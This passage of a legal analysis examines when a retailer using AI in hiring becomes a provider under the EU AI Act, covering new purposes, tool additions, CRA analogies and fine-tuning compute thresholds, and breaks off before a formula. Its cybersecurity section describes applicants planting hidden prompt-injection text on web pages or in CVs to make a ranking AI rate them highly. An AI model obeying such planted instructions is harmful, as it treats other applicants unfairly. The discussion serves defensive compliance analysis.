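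If a new purpose requires a standing instruction or an established practice, one employee's question is not enough. The company is the deployer, so an employee who breaks its rules has not changed what it uses the assistant for. This defence is weaker if the company has no rules on such use, and it probably fails if the personnel department knows that managers rank applicants this way and welcomes it. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing told the news service MLex that companies try to anticipate unauthorised use through policies and training. A policy that nobody enforces would be poor evidence of what the company intended.

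The manager might then save the question as a prompt for later vacancies. This seems to matter less than sharing it, because a private shortcut is still one person's habit. If the personnel department puts the prompt in a shared library under the title "Rank applicants" and tells every store to use it, the retailer has written something very close to instructions for use.

The retailer's paragraph in the orchestrator's instructions is a clearer case, as is a separate subagent definition called "applicant ranker". Either would apply to every vacancy until someone removed it, so the retailer has very probably given the assistant a purpose.

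The retailer may be able to try out the definition before it takes on a provider's duties. As Schnurr explains, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemption would probably cover ranking invented CVs but not ranking this week's real applicants, even if the retailer called that a trial.

The subagent definition was already high-risk when a manager read each rating and made the decision, because human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. Automating the whole process, so that the orchestrator sends every CV for rating as soon as it arrives, does not change that classification, but the retailer can no longer argue that the use is casual. The legal position would be different if the orchestrator had written the ranking instruction itself, without anyone at the retailer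 deciding on it.

### What the instruction asks for

Even a permanent instruction does not trigger point (c) unless it asks for something high-risk. The European Commission gives a number of recruitment examples in its draft guidelines, and several come in pairs that differ very little. The examples describe complete systems, but each could equally be an instruction to a general-purpose assistant:

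| Instruction to the assistant | The Commission's view of a comparable system |
|---|---|
| Write a job description from the tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Decide which qualifications the job requires, then write the description | High-risk |
| Check applicants' professional licences against an official register and report "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
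| Check applicants' records and online activity and give each a risk score | High-risk, and not exempt because it involves profiling |
| Organise the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search | Exempt |
| Search CV databases and professional sites for people who meet set criteria, and produce a shortlist | High-risk |

A vendor would probably have to develop and release a new feature to move a purpose-built product from the first row to the second. With a general-purpose assistant, the retailer can make the same move by deleting a list of qualifications from the prompt and asking the assistant to supply its own. The employee who makes this edit may see it as a way to save a recruiter some typing.

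For the exempt rows, the provider has to document and register the exemption, but the retailer becomes a provider under point (c) only if the system becomes high-risk. If its instruction is exempt, the retailer is not a provider by this route, and the assistant's actual provider does not know about the instruction. The Act does not seem to specify who should then document the exemption. The retailer would be wise to do it anyway, since it would otherwise have nothing to show an authority that disputed the exemption.

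Schnurr discusses two variants in which it is uncertain both how settled the use is and what it involves. In the first, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Staff in the personnel department still screen and rank candidates manually, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some have it systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is connected closely enough to a high-risk purpose to trigger point (c).

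The summaries are probably the safer of the two uses. The European Commission accepts that a tool may fall outside the recruitment category if it only presents facts, for example by displaying an unaltered employment history. A summary does alter the original, because the assistant leaves out some of the details, and a recruiter who reads only the summary will judge the applicant without them. But if an employee occasionally asks for a summary and has the full CV open beside it, this looks like ordinary use of a general assistant.

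A comparison of candidates is closer to being high-risk. A table of degrees and years of experience is still descriptive, but the Commission regards assessing how well a candidate's profile fits the selection criteria as high-risk. If the assistant added a "suitability" column, the table would become an evaluation. According to indicators that DLA Piper draws from the draft, a tool is more likely to be high-risk if it produces an output for each individual, contributes to a substantive decision, and operates within the same decision context, such as recruitment. A comparison that recruiters rely on meets all three. Whether the company has given the assistant a new purpose would then depend on whether it expects its recruiters to work this way. It clearly does if it requires an AI comparison in every personnel file.

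In Schnurr's second variant, university teachers use the assistant to draft assignments and exam exercises from their course materials and generate sample solutions. They mark the students' answers by hand against these solutions. Annex III also covers education, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines a system that grades university students is high-risk, but the same system is not high-risk in a language-learning app that doesn't lead to accreditation.

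Drafting an exercise doesn't evaluate anyone, so it seems unlikely to make the university a provider. Sample solutions are less straightforward because they set the standard for marking, and an error in one could affect a whole class. In the Commission's job-description example, a system that decides which qualifications a job requires is high-risk, while one that only writes up a recruiter's list is exempt. By analogy, a system that decides what counts as a correct answer might also be high-risk. Human involvement cannot take a use out of Annex III, but the Commission accepts that it can help show that a task is only preparatory. A teacher who works through the sample solution and corrects it before marking therefore has a good argument that the assistant's work was only preparatory to the assessment.

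Schnurr warns that a low threshold in either variant could turn a great many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate, risk-based approach. This concern is fair because general-purpose assistants are now ordinary office software, and someone in almost any organisation that employs people will have pasted a CV into one.

### Systems that are marketed for everything

The assistant may already have been high-risk before the retailer wrote its instruction, contrary to the assumption so far. Paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is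 high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

The relevant materials include the instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. A provider cannot avoid the result just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it effectively promotes them through its examples or product positioning. The Commission expects limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

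Suppose the assistant's provider advertises it for any task in a business and its terms do not mention hiring. Under paragraph 12, the assistant was already high-risk when it went on sale. Point (c) would then not apply to the retailer's instruction, because that point covers only systems that become high-risk through the new purpose. The assistant's provider would be responsible for the conformity assessment, and the retailer would be a deployer using the assistant for one of its intended purposes.

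The retailer should not rely on this inference. If the provider's own classification stands until an authority intervenes, as Schnurr holds for point (b), the assistant is still within point (c), because its provider has not classified it as high-risk. The retailer may also be the provider of its own hiring system under Article 3(3), whatever the status of the assistant inside it. Even if point (c) does not apply, if the assistant's provider has never assessed it for hiring, the retailer is ranking applicants with a high-risk system that nobody has shown to meet the requirements.

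Paragraph 12 also fits awkwardly with Article 25. If a general-purpose system is already high-risk unless its provider has excluded high-risk uses, point (c) will mostly apply to customers who ignore an exclusion. The wording of point (c) suggests a much broader role, since it expressly includes general-purpose systems and does not mention breach of terms. Hacker and Holweg argue that point (c) would be pointless if all general-purpose systems were already high-risk, and their argument is only slightly weaker here.

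Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*, which reproduces a recital to the Act, gives further reason for doubt. Under the recital, general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves or as components of other high-risk systems, and their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of those high-risk systems. The recital refers to "other providers" who use general-purpose systems in this way, which seems to imply that the company that puts the system to a high-risk use is often a different provider from the one that made it.

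DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming that the company that directs a high-risk use bears the regulatory burden. It also reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems already have high-risk purposes. These readings are difficult to reconcile because, if the presumption applies to the assistant, its provider has high-risk duties before any customer has directed it to do anything.

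### Usage policies and sales pages

Because paragraph 12 depends on what the provider has written, two assistants with the same abilities can have different legal status. Before the Commission published its draft, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argued in CEE Legal Matters that providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk purpose and merely not preventing that use, unless their documentation referred to the high-risk use. The article also gave the opposing argument, that a provider whose acceptable-use policy includes a high-risk application has acknowledged it as a function of the system. As some support for this argument, the article cited the Act's provision on cooperation between market surveillance authorities, which covers general-purpose systems that can be used for at least one high-risk purpose.

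In paragraph 12, the Commission largely adopts the stricter view and goes beyond it, since a provider can now acquire a high-risk purpose by saying nothing. By January 2025, before the guidance came out, some providers were already adding licence terms that ruled out high-risk uses.

A flat ban on screening job applicants protects the provider best, but only if its marketing is consistent with the ban. DLA Piper observes, however, that many general-purpose providers advertise their products for a wide range of uses, including personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A provider that bans CV screening in its terms but shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates in its advertising has probably not excluded the use.

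A usage policy might instead allow customers to use the assistant in hiring as long as a person reviews the results. That condition may be sensible, but the provider has still accepted recruitment as a use rather than excluded it. Under paragraph 12, this provider is probably in much the same position as one whose policy doesn't mention hiring, and may even be in a worse one because it has shown that it had recruitment in mind.

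The position is less clear when a provider permits a high-risk use only for some customers. CEE Legal Matters asks whether all of ChatGPT would be high-risk if OpenAI forbade customers to screen CVs with it but made an exception for a few valuable clients. One possible answer is that the two versions are different systems because they have different intended purposes. It would be disproportionate to give every other customer the duties of a high-risk deployer because of a contract they have never seen. But the Act does not say that one product can be two systems depending on the contract, and paragraph 12 does not mention the possibility.

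If the retailer tells the assistant to rank applicants despite the provider's ban, it cannot argue that hiring was already among the assistant's purposes, and point (c) straightforwardly applies. The retailer also loses the provider's help, because the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore read the provider's sales pages and terms before writing the ranking instruction, and keep dated copies of both. Savova said that the most advanced adopters of AI already look at acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences.

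### Industry's objection and the case for paragraph 12

Business groups oppose paragraph 12. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that they warn the draft could classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, argues in its submission that the Commission has abandoned the Act's risk-based approach and would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if any potential high-risk use downstream "is not prevented". BSA wants classification to depend on a system's intended purpose rather than on what other companies do with it, and asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses.

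That sentence is hard to defend as drafted. The Act uses "reasonably foreseeable" to describe misuse, which the Commission places outside the intended purpose two paragraphs earlier. Wilson Sonsini reads the draft as confirming that foreseeable misuse does not in itself form part of the intended purpose. But if a provider's ability to foresee that customers will rank applicants helps make ranking an intended purpose, much of the distinction disappears. DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, has asked for a clearer separation between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

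BSA's description of the rule is nevertheless too broad. Under paragraph 12, the test is whether the provider has presented the system as suitable for everything and failed to exclude high-risk uses consistently. The paragraph does not require a provider to prevent those uses, and its reference to foreseeable uses comes after the test and depends on it. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas likewise accuses industry of attacking a straw man, and adds that today's models will readily perform a high-risk task if asked.

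The best argument for paragraph 12 is that a company should not be able to profit from a use while disclaiming responsibility for it. Without such a rule, the assistant's provider could sell licences to personnel departments by promoting the assistant's ability to process CVs, and leave each customer to become a provider by writing a prompt. The retailer did not train the model, cannot inspect its training data, and may know little about how the assistant treats a foreign name or a gap in employment. The assistant's provider is much better placed to find out.

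The provider may not be able to carry out the assessment that would follow. Annex III covers eight areas, from recruitment to border control, and assessing one assistant for every listed use would be an enormous task. For hiring alone, the result would depend on the job, the prompt and the applicants, which only the retailer knows.

Most providers would presumably respond by excluding high-risk uses more carefully, since this is far cheaper than assessing them. If they also stopped advertising their assistants for recruitment, paragraph 12 would have had some benefit, because customers would no longer buy the assistants for that purpose. But a retailer that still used one to rank applicants would again fall under point (c), and the assistant's provider would have no duty under Article 25(2) to help it.

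## Giving new tools to a subagent already assessed as high-risk

Suppose the retailer keeps the vendor's CV-ranking system, which was assessed for entry-level shop jobs, and gives it new tools through the orchestrator. The retailer first adds web search, then a tool that analyses video recordings, and finally the ability to email rejections to applicants ranked near the bottom.

Adding a tool can be a very small technical change. If the vendor's product accepts outside tools, the retailer adds an entry with the tool's name, a description of when to use it and the login details. The model inside the ranking system can then call the tool without any change to its weights.

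Because the system is already high-risk, the retailer becomes a provider only if adding a tool is a substantial modification under Article 25(1)(b). If the vendor built the connection point for tools but did not consider these three in its conformity assessment, the retailer has to check whether each one affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

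### When a change affects compliance

The word "affected" in Article 3(23) is hard to interpret. On the broadest reading, any change in accuracy affects compliance, even an improvement, so very few software updates would be excluded. The narrowest reading, which counts only a change that makes the system break a requirement, can hardly be right. A new conformity assessment is supposed to establish whether the changed system complies, so the retailer would need the result before it knew whether it had to do the assessment.

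A more sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the original assessment no longer gives good reason to believe the system complies. The Commission's Blue Guide supports this. According to Schnurr, the Guide treats a changed product as new if (1) its performance, purpose or type has changed in an unforeseen way, (2) its hazards have changed or its risk has risen, and (3) someone makes it available or puts it into service.

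A product that merely works better does not meet the second criterion. The guide has a parallel test for software and accepts that updates and repairs may count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The guide is not binding, and Article 3(23) does not mention an increase in risk. But a recital to the AI Act ties substantial modification to this body of law, and the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a similar, binding definition.

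Schnurr suggests that the AI Office adopt similar criteria, covering new functions that create new or greater risks, and significant changes in how well the system does its job or in qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Schnurr's examples of changes that may affect compliance include giving a system functions that let it use external tools and act more autonomously, as the retailer is doing.

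### Four layers of change

Schnurr also proposes sorting changes by the layer at which they occur. The last column applies this to the retailer.

| Layer | Changes that Schnurr lists | Example in the CV-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, training on human feedback, changes of architecture, new types of data | The model learns to process video as well as text |
| System | External tools, further data sources, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities | The system gains web search |
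| Safeguards | Changed input or output filters, replaced guardrails, different safety thresholds | The retailer turns off a filter that hides applicants' photographs |
| Organisation | Changes to human oversight, to responsibility for monitoring, or to who controls the system | Recruiters stop checking the list before rejections go out |

The layers are a proposal for future guidance, and the Act does not treat changes at one layer as more serious than changes at another. They are useful mainly for drawing attention to changes that a technical team may not think of as changes to the product. For example, if the retailer adds a line to the system prompt telling the system to search whenever a CV is unclear, this may alter the rankings more than a minor model update would. A single new tool can also affect several layers, as the power to send rejections does.

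The retailer could instead leave the ranking system alone and give the tool to the orchestrator, which would search the web and attach the results to each CV. The retailer could argue that only the input has changed, but as with the extracts in the joined pipeline, that argument is not very strong. The retailer's position is much stronger if the orchestrator acts only after the ranking is finished, for example by reading the list and writing the rejections, because the vendor's system still does just what the vendor assessed.

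Even then, the retailer has built a larger hiring system in which an automatic step decides who is rejected, and the retailer is probably the provider of that system under Article 3(3). Moving a tool from the subagent to the orchestrator may therefore change which provision makes the retailer a provider without relieving it of a provider's duties.

### Web search

The effect of web search depends on what the system looks up. If it may only consult a fixed list of official sites to find out what a foreign vocational certificate covers, it still ranks applicants on their CVs but can interpret them better. The retailer should test this, but the vendor's assessment probably remains a good guide to the system's compliance, in which case adding web search is not a substantial modification.

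By contrast, an open search for applicants' names may find a court report about another person with the same name, which the system may then hold against the applicant. It may also find a great deal about one applicant and nothing about the next. The vendor measured accuracy on CVs alone, so its figures don't show how the system performs with this extra material. Article 15 also requires consistent performance over the system's lifetime, but an applicant's rank could now change from week to week because a website has changed.

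The effect on data governance is less direct. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to suit its purpose and setting. Search results are not part of that data, but once the system uses them, a test set of CVs no longer represents what it works with.

Cybersecurity is probably the more serious concern. An applicant could attempt prompt injection by putting a line on a personal website, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to rate the applicant highly. Applicants can try the same thing in a CV, and the vendor should have prepared for that, but with open search the text can come from any page on the internet, and someone else could plant it to harm an applicant. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs.

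*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for agent providers, recommends using controls outside the generative model to keep an agent's privileges to a minimum. For the retailer, this means that the search tool itself should refuse every site not on the list. Instructing the model to visit only listed sites would be weaker, because planted text might cause the model to ignore the instruction.

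Adding an open search for information about applicants is probably a substantial modification because of its effects on accuracy and cybersecurity alone. The system still ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, which is the purpose it was assessed for, but a modification can be substantial without changing the purpose.

### Video analysis

Schnurr's conclusion about the retailer's video feature covers a package of changes that also includes promotions and new company data. Here, the only change is the video tool, which recommends whether candidates fit the position. The system still assesses only outside applicants.

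Even so, the tool is very probably a substantial modification, because the vendor validated a system that reads text. Nobody has tested whether the new recommendations are worse for people with a strong accent, a speech impediment or a poor camera. The vendor's test data contains no recordings, so the retailer cannot answer this from the existing documentation.

Analysing video also makes human oversight harder. A recruiter who doubts a ranking based on a CV can check the CV. To check a recommendation based on a video, the recruiter has to watch the recording, and may still not know whether the system responded to the answer, the voice or the background. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly.

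The purpose has arguably changed too, because the vendor assessed the system for ranking candidates against a set competency profile, and general "fit" for a position may include much that is not in the profile. If the tool infers emotions from applicants' faces or voices, the retailer probably cannot use it at all, even after a new conformity assessment. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban probably extends to recruitment.

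A tool that only transcribes what applicants say is a closer case, because the ranking system still receives text. But it now receives spoken answers instead of CVs, and transcription errors may be more common for some accents. Unless the vendor tested the system on interview transcripts, the retailer would find it hard to rely on the original assessment.

The video example also shows why the matter cannot be decided by layer. If the vendor's model processes the recordings itself, Schnurr's list places the new type of data at the model layer. If a separate tool analyses them and returns a score, the change is at the system layer. The applicant faces much the same risk either way.

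### Power to send rejections

The power to send rejections leaves the ranking and its accuracy unchanged, but the system now emails everyone below a cut-off without waiting for a recruiter. Mistakes can therefore do more harm. A recruiter might previously have noticed a good applicant near the bottom of the list, but now that applicant receives a rejection and may accept a job elsewhere before anyone looks.

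Under Article 14's human oversight requirement, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. The vendor presumably met this requirement by assuming that a recruiter would read the list and make the decision. If so, giving the subagent the new tools removes the arrangement the vendor's assessment depended on, and is probably a substantial modification.

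Human involvement does not affect whether the system is high-risk, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of compliance. Removing the recruiter may therefore turn the retailer into the system's provider.

The retailer could avoid much of this by having the system draft the rejections and hold them until a recruiter releases them. This is close to ordinary office work, and if the vendor assumed that a recruiter would make each decision, that would still be true. The argument is weaker if the recruiter can release 400 drafts at once with a "send all" button. The retailer would then need to show that recruiters open some of the applications and sometimes disagree with the system.

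Whether the purpose has also changed depends on the vendor's documents. Ranking and rejecting applicants both fall under recruitment in Annex III, so adding rejections does not move the system from one listed use to another. But if the instructions describe the system as helping recruiters draw up a shortlist, sending rejections automatically goes beyond that. Nannini and colleagues also include the data protection rules on automated decisions in their list of rules that apply to recruitment agents. These rules may restrict automatic rejections whoever the provider is.

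The effect of a new tool also depends on the tools already in place. If the subagent has only web search, planted text can move an applicant down a list that a recruiter will read, but if it can also send rejections, the same text can end the application. A retailer that assessed each tool separately could miss this, so it should assess each new tool together with everything the system can already do.

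### More jobs, promotions and changed settings

The retailer can also alter its legal position without adding any tools, by using the system for promotions or for more types of job, or by changing the weights and cut-off on the vendor's settings page. (A further variant in Schnurr's paper, periodic retraining, changes the model itself.)

Promotion is the easiest to classify, because it moves the system from one listed use to another. If the vendor did not foresee this use, the retailer becomes a provider by running its employees' CVs through the system, even if the system itself is unchanged. A practical reason for this strictness is that employees may not have updated their CVs since they were hired, so the system could rank someone the retailer has trained for years below a recent hire with an up-to-date CV.

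It is less clear whether using the system for more types of job changes its purpose, but asking whether the wider use affects compliance may often settle the matter. If the vendor tested the system on applicants for shop work, the results probably also hold for shelf-stackers in the warehouse. But those results are poor evidence of how well it ranks accountants, whose CVs contain professional qualifications that hardly appear in the test data. Using it for accountants therefore probably affects compliance, even if one thinks the purpose is still "ranking applicants". This assumes that a new use can count as a "change to an AI system" when the software stays the same, as Schnurr's treatment of purpose implies.

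Lowering the shortlist cut-off is less worrying than raising it, because a lower cut-off normally lets more applicants through to a recruiter. Changing the weights can do more harm. If the retailer gives nearly all the weight to unbroken employment, the system will tend to rank parents who have taken time off lower. The retailer has to consider such effects when it goes outside the range of settings that the vendor assessed, even if it only moves a slider. If the system can also send rejections, the cut-off may determine who is rejected without review, so a change to it that used to be minor could become important.

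### Software examples from the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. As Schnurr explains, the CRA's definition covers a change made after a product is placed on the market that affects its compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. The Commission also asks whether the original risk assessment anticipated the new or increased risk, although the definition does not mention foresight.

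Schnurr could use only a draft of the Commission's guidance on the CRA. The European Commission announced the final version on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, but several of its 67 practical examples concern small changes to software.

Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance* gives the example of a manufacturer that adds a "remember me" option to a login page. The option stores login tokens on the user's device, where someone could steal them and take over the session. The original risk assessment did not cover this risk, so even this small feature is a substantial modification. A patch that fixes a flaw in the software's input checks is not a substantial modification, because it adds no new purpose or exposure.

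In general, the effect of a change matters rather than its size. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, makes the same point about a diagnostics export, which may expose data that previously stayed inside the product. SCHUTZWERK advises manufacturers to check before each release which interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments and dependencies have changed. This checklist suits the retailer's tools, since web search adds an interface and a dependency on outside pages, video analysis adds a data flow, and the power to send rejections is a new privilege.

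The Commission also asks whether an update creates new attack scenarios or "changes the potential impact of previously identified attack scenarios" (as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin). The rejections closely fit the second case. A CV with hidden instructions could already distort the ranking, but it can now cause the system to reject other applicants before anyone reads their CVs.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, security updates generally do not count as substantial modifications, even if they involve large technical changes. But according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, a security update may count as one if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in a way that the risk assessment did not foresee. By analogy, a tool that the retailer adds for safety reasons should usually be acceptable under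 the AI Act, but its safety purpose would not guarantee this.

The thresholds in the CRA guidance do not carry over to the AI Act, and Schnurr values the guidance mainly for its method. A video tool could be secure and still treat applicants unfairly, which matters under the AI Act but not under the CRA. The CRA may not apply to the ranking system at all. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software that customers only access remotely is usually outside the CRA's scope.

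Under the provision reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*, a third party that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if it also makes the product available on the market. A retailer that modifies software for its own recruiters does not do this, but it can still become a provider under Article 25(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has no such condition.

If a third party's change does not affect the cybersecurity of the whole product, Addleshaw Goddard notes, the third party's duties under the CRA cover only the modified part, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. The AI Act makes the modifier the provider of the whole system, although under the Blue Guide the modifier need not repeat tests on aspects the change has not affected.

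The Commission also distinguishes modifying a product from integrating it into a new one. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted the components. The same distinction would help under the AI Act. If a retailer buys a separately assessed video product and has the orchestrator combine the video scores with the CV ranking, it has arguably modified neither product but built a third system that nobody has assessed. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the CRA interacts with the AI Act.

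### How far a new tool changes a system

Some researchers think that tools change a system much more deeply than the law recognises. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that autonomy depends on a system's architecture and is not a matter of degree. They hold that even an advanced model has no agency if it only answers once, but acquires it when software runs the model in a loop, so that it can act, observe the result and act again. In their example, a deployer that puts an openly available model in such a loop and connects it to a live database has "fundamentally altered the system's agency".

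A ranking system that reads each CV once and returns a score does the same thing for every applicant. When the retailer adds web search as the first tool, the system may look up one applicant and not another, and what it finds may lead it to search again. The vendor's tests did not cover any of this behaviour. A second tool may change how the system works less than the first did, because it adds to a loop that already exists.

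But the argument does not show that every new tool is a substantial modification. The deployer in Osmond and Jego's example has built a new system, because it starts with a bare model that has no assessed purpose or conformity assessment to compare with. Article 3(23) also defines a substantial modification by its effect on compliance or purpose, not by how much agency it adds. A tool that looks up certificates on an official site and a tool that sends rejections both give the ranking system more agency, but only the second lets it reject someone.

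Osmond and Jego could reply that agency and purpose are connected, because they think an agent's system prompt and tools set the bounds of its purpose. On that view, every new tool extends the purpose. This is probably a good description of what an agent can do, but the Act defines the intended purpose as the use for which someone intends the system. Adding a calculator would extend what the ranking system can do without giving it a new purpose.

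Nannini and colleagues offer a more practical test. They argue that the rules applying to an agent depend mainly on its field of use, the kinds of external action it takes and whose rights it affects, and very little on its internal architecture. They recommend that providers keep a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The retailer could keep one too, and look most closely at any tool that gives the ranking system new information about applicants or new ways to act on them.

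Industry's concern is the opposite of Osmond and Jego's. When the Commission consulted on the CRA guidance, the Cybersecurity Coalition feared that routine security fixes would create disproportionate burdens. The Coalition says in *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* that the final text reduces this risk. Schnurr similarly argues that if the AI Office reads "substantial modification" in the AI Act too broadly, providers and deployers may stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Frequent updates are a normal part of maintaining AI systems, so Schnurr wants routine ones to remain outside the rule.

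If every new tool made the retailer a provider, the retailer would have a strong reason to avoid even tools that would probably make the system safer, such as one that detects hidden text in CVs or one that shows recruiters which passage led to a score. Osmond and Jego are right that tools deserve as much scrutiny as changes to the model, but the outcome of that scrutiny should depend on what the tool does.

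Article 25(1)(b) is about the system, which can change a great deal while the model stays the same. The retailer therefore can't rely on Hacker and Holweg's suggestion that tool calls do not significantly modify the underlying model.

More specific guidance would make these judgements easier. Schnurr asks the AI Office to list changes that do and do not count, and points to the EU's guidance on medical device software, which combines such examples with a flowchart. Schnurr also wants engineers and product teams, who are most likely to connect a new tool, to be able to use the guidance.

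### What the vendor has assessed in advance

The analysis of all three grants would change if the vendor had planned for them. If it had tested the ranking system with web search limited to official sites, and with rejections that a recruiter releases one by one, the retailer could turn on both functions and remain a deployer. A narrower assessment would have meant less work for the vendor but more for the retailer.

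Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance at the initial assessment, so the retailer can check there for web search. If the instructions do not mention it, the retailer should assume that the vendor has not assessed it and ask the vendor before connecting it.

It is less clear how specific the vendor's foresight has to be. The vendor expected customers to connect something, since it built a connection point for outside tools, and it might write that customers "may connect any tool". But Article 3(23) refers to what the provider foresaw or planned *in the conformity assessment*, and a vendor cannot have assessed the risks of a tool it never considered. If a general sentence were enough, vendors could stop the rule on substantial modifications from applying by adding that sentence to their manuals.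 Schnurr makes a related point about systems that continue to learn after sale, whose changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The vendor cannot reasonably test every tool that a customer might choose, but it could assess a class of tools and define its limits. For example, it might allow tools that only read information, use a fixed list of sources and return no personal data about applicants. Those limits would let a retailer connect a dictionary of job titles but not a search engine for social media. The vendor could also make the system reject any tool outside the class. This would restrict the retailer but also protect it from accidentally becoming a provider.

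Some vendors may prefer to sell separate editions, one with web search and one without. Orrick reports that, under the CRA, the Commission regards software variants with different components, configurations or enabled functions as distinct products. If the same approach applied to the AI Act, a retailer that bought the edition without search could not connect its own search tool and rely on the vendor's assessment of the edition with search. The vendor would have assessed its own search tool, with its filters and list of sites, and the retailer's tool might have neither.

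## Fine-tuning a subagent on company data

The retailer's recruiters have decided on 25,000 applications for shop jobs, and the personnel department wants the CV-ranking system to choose more as they do. Suppose the system runs on a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. A separate company developed the model and released it for anyone to download, and the vendor lets the retailer train its own copy further. The retailer fine-tunes the model by feeding in each old CV and job description with the recruiter's decision, and the training software gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts those decisions better. Unlike changing the system's prompts or tools, fine-tuning changes the model itself.

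The retailer may well have become the provider of the high-risk hiring system by substantially modifying it under Article 25(1)(b). Being the provider of a general-purpose AI model is a separate role with its own test and duties, and a fine-tuning run of this size is far too small to give the retailer that role.

### Model rules and system rules

The Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly require the provider to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The high-risk rules, which apply to systems, cover whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly. A company can be the provider of a hiring system that runs on someone else's model, as the vendor is here.

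The high-risk rules will not apply to the retailer until December 2027, but the model rules have applied since August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that by the end of that month the Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content. A company that fine-tunes a model now should therefore check whether it has become that model's provider.

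National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office also oversees systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If the retailer became the provider of both the model and the hiring system, the AI Office might supervise the hiring system as well as the model.

### The one-third criterion

Under recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the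 original model.

The Commission expects a modification on that scale to change the model enough that authorities and companies building on the model need new documentation. The modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training data. If the original model has systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change that risk.

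Some companies cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it. For them, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed number:

- a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², for any other general-purpose model.

The Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ level is among the most advanced, and the Commission's indicative level for calling a model general-purpose at all is 10²³. The fallbacks therefore treat the original model as about as small as models of its class normally get. A company that cannot find out the real figure will usually face a lower threshold than one that can, so asking the developer is worthwhile.

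CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's briefing, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, so a small run could in principle be enough. For example, training an advanced model with little compute to stop refusing requests for help with weapons might greatly change its systemic risk. The retailer's run does not do this and is more likely to make the model narrower. Even if that could be called a change in generality, a model that can only rank CVs is no longer general-purpose. The Commission takes the same view of a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it.

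The Commission does not seem to have revised the criterion by early December 2026. In its FAQ, it repeats the criterion and the fallbacks unchanged, and says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the original, rather than evidence of a new version.

### A worked calculation

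For large language models of the common "dense" design, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission accepts this approximation:

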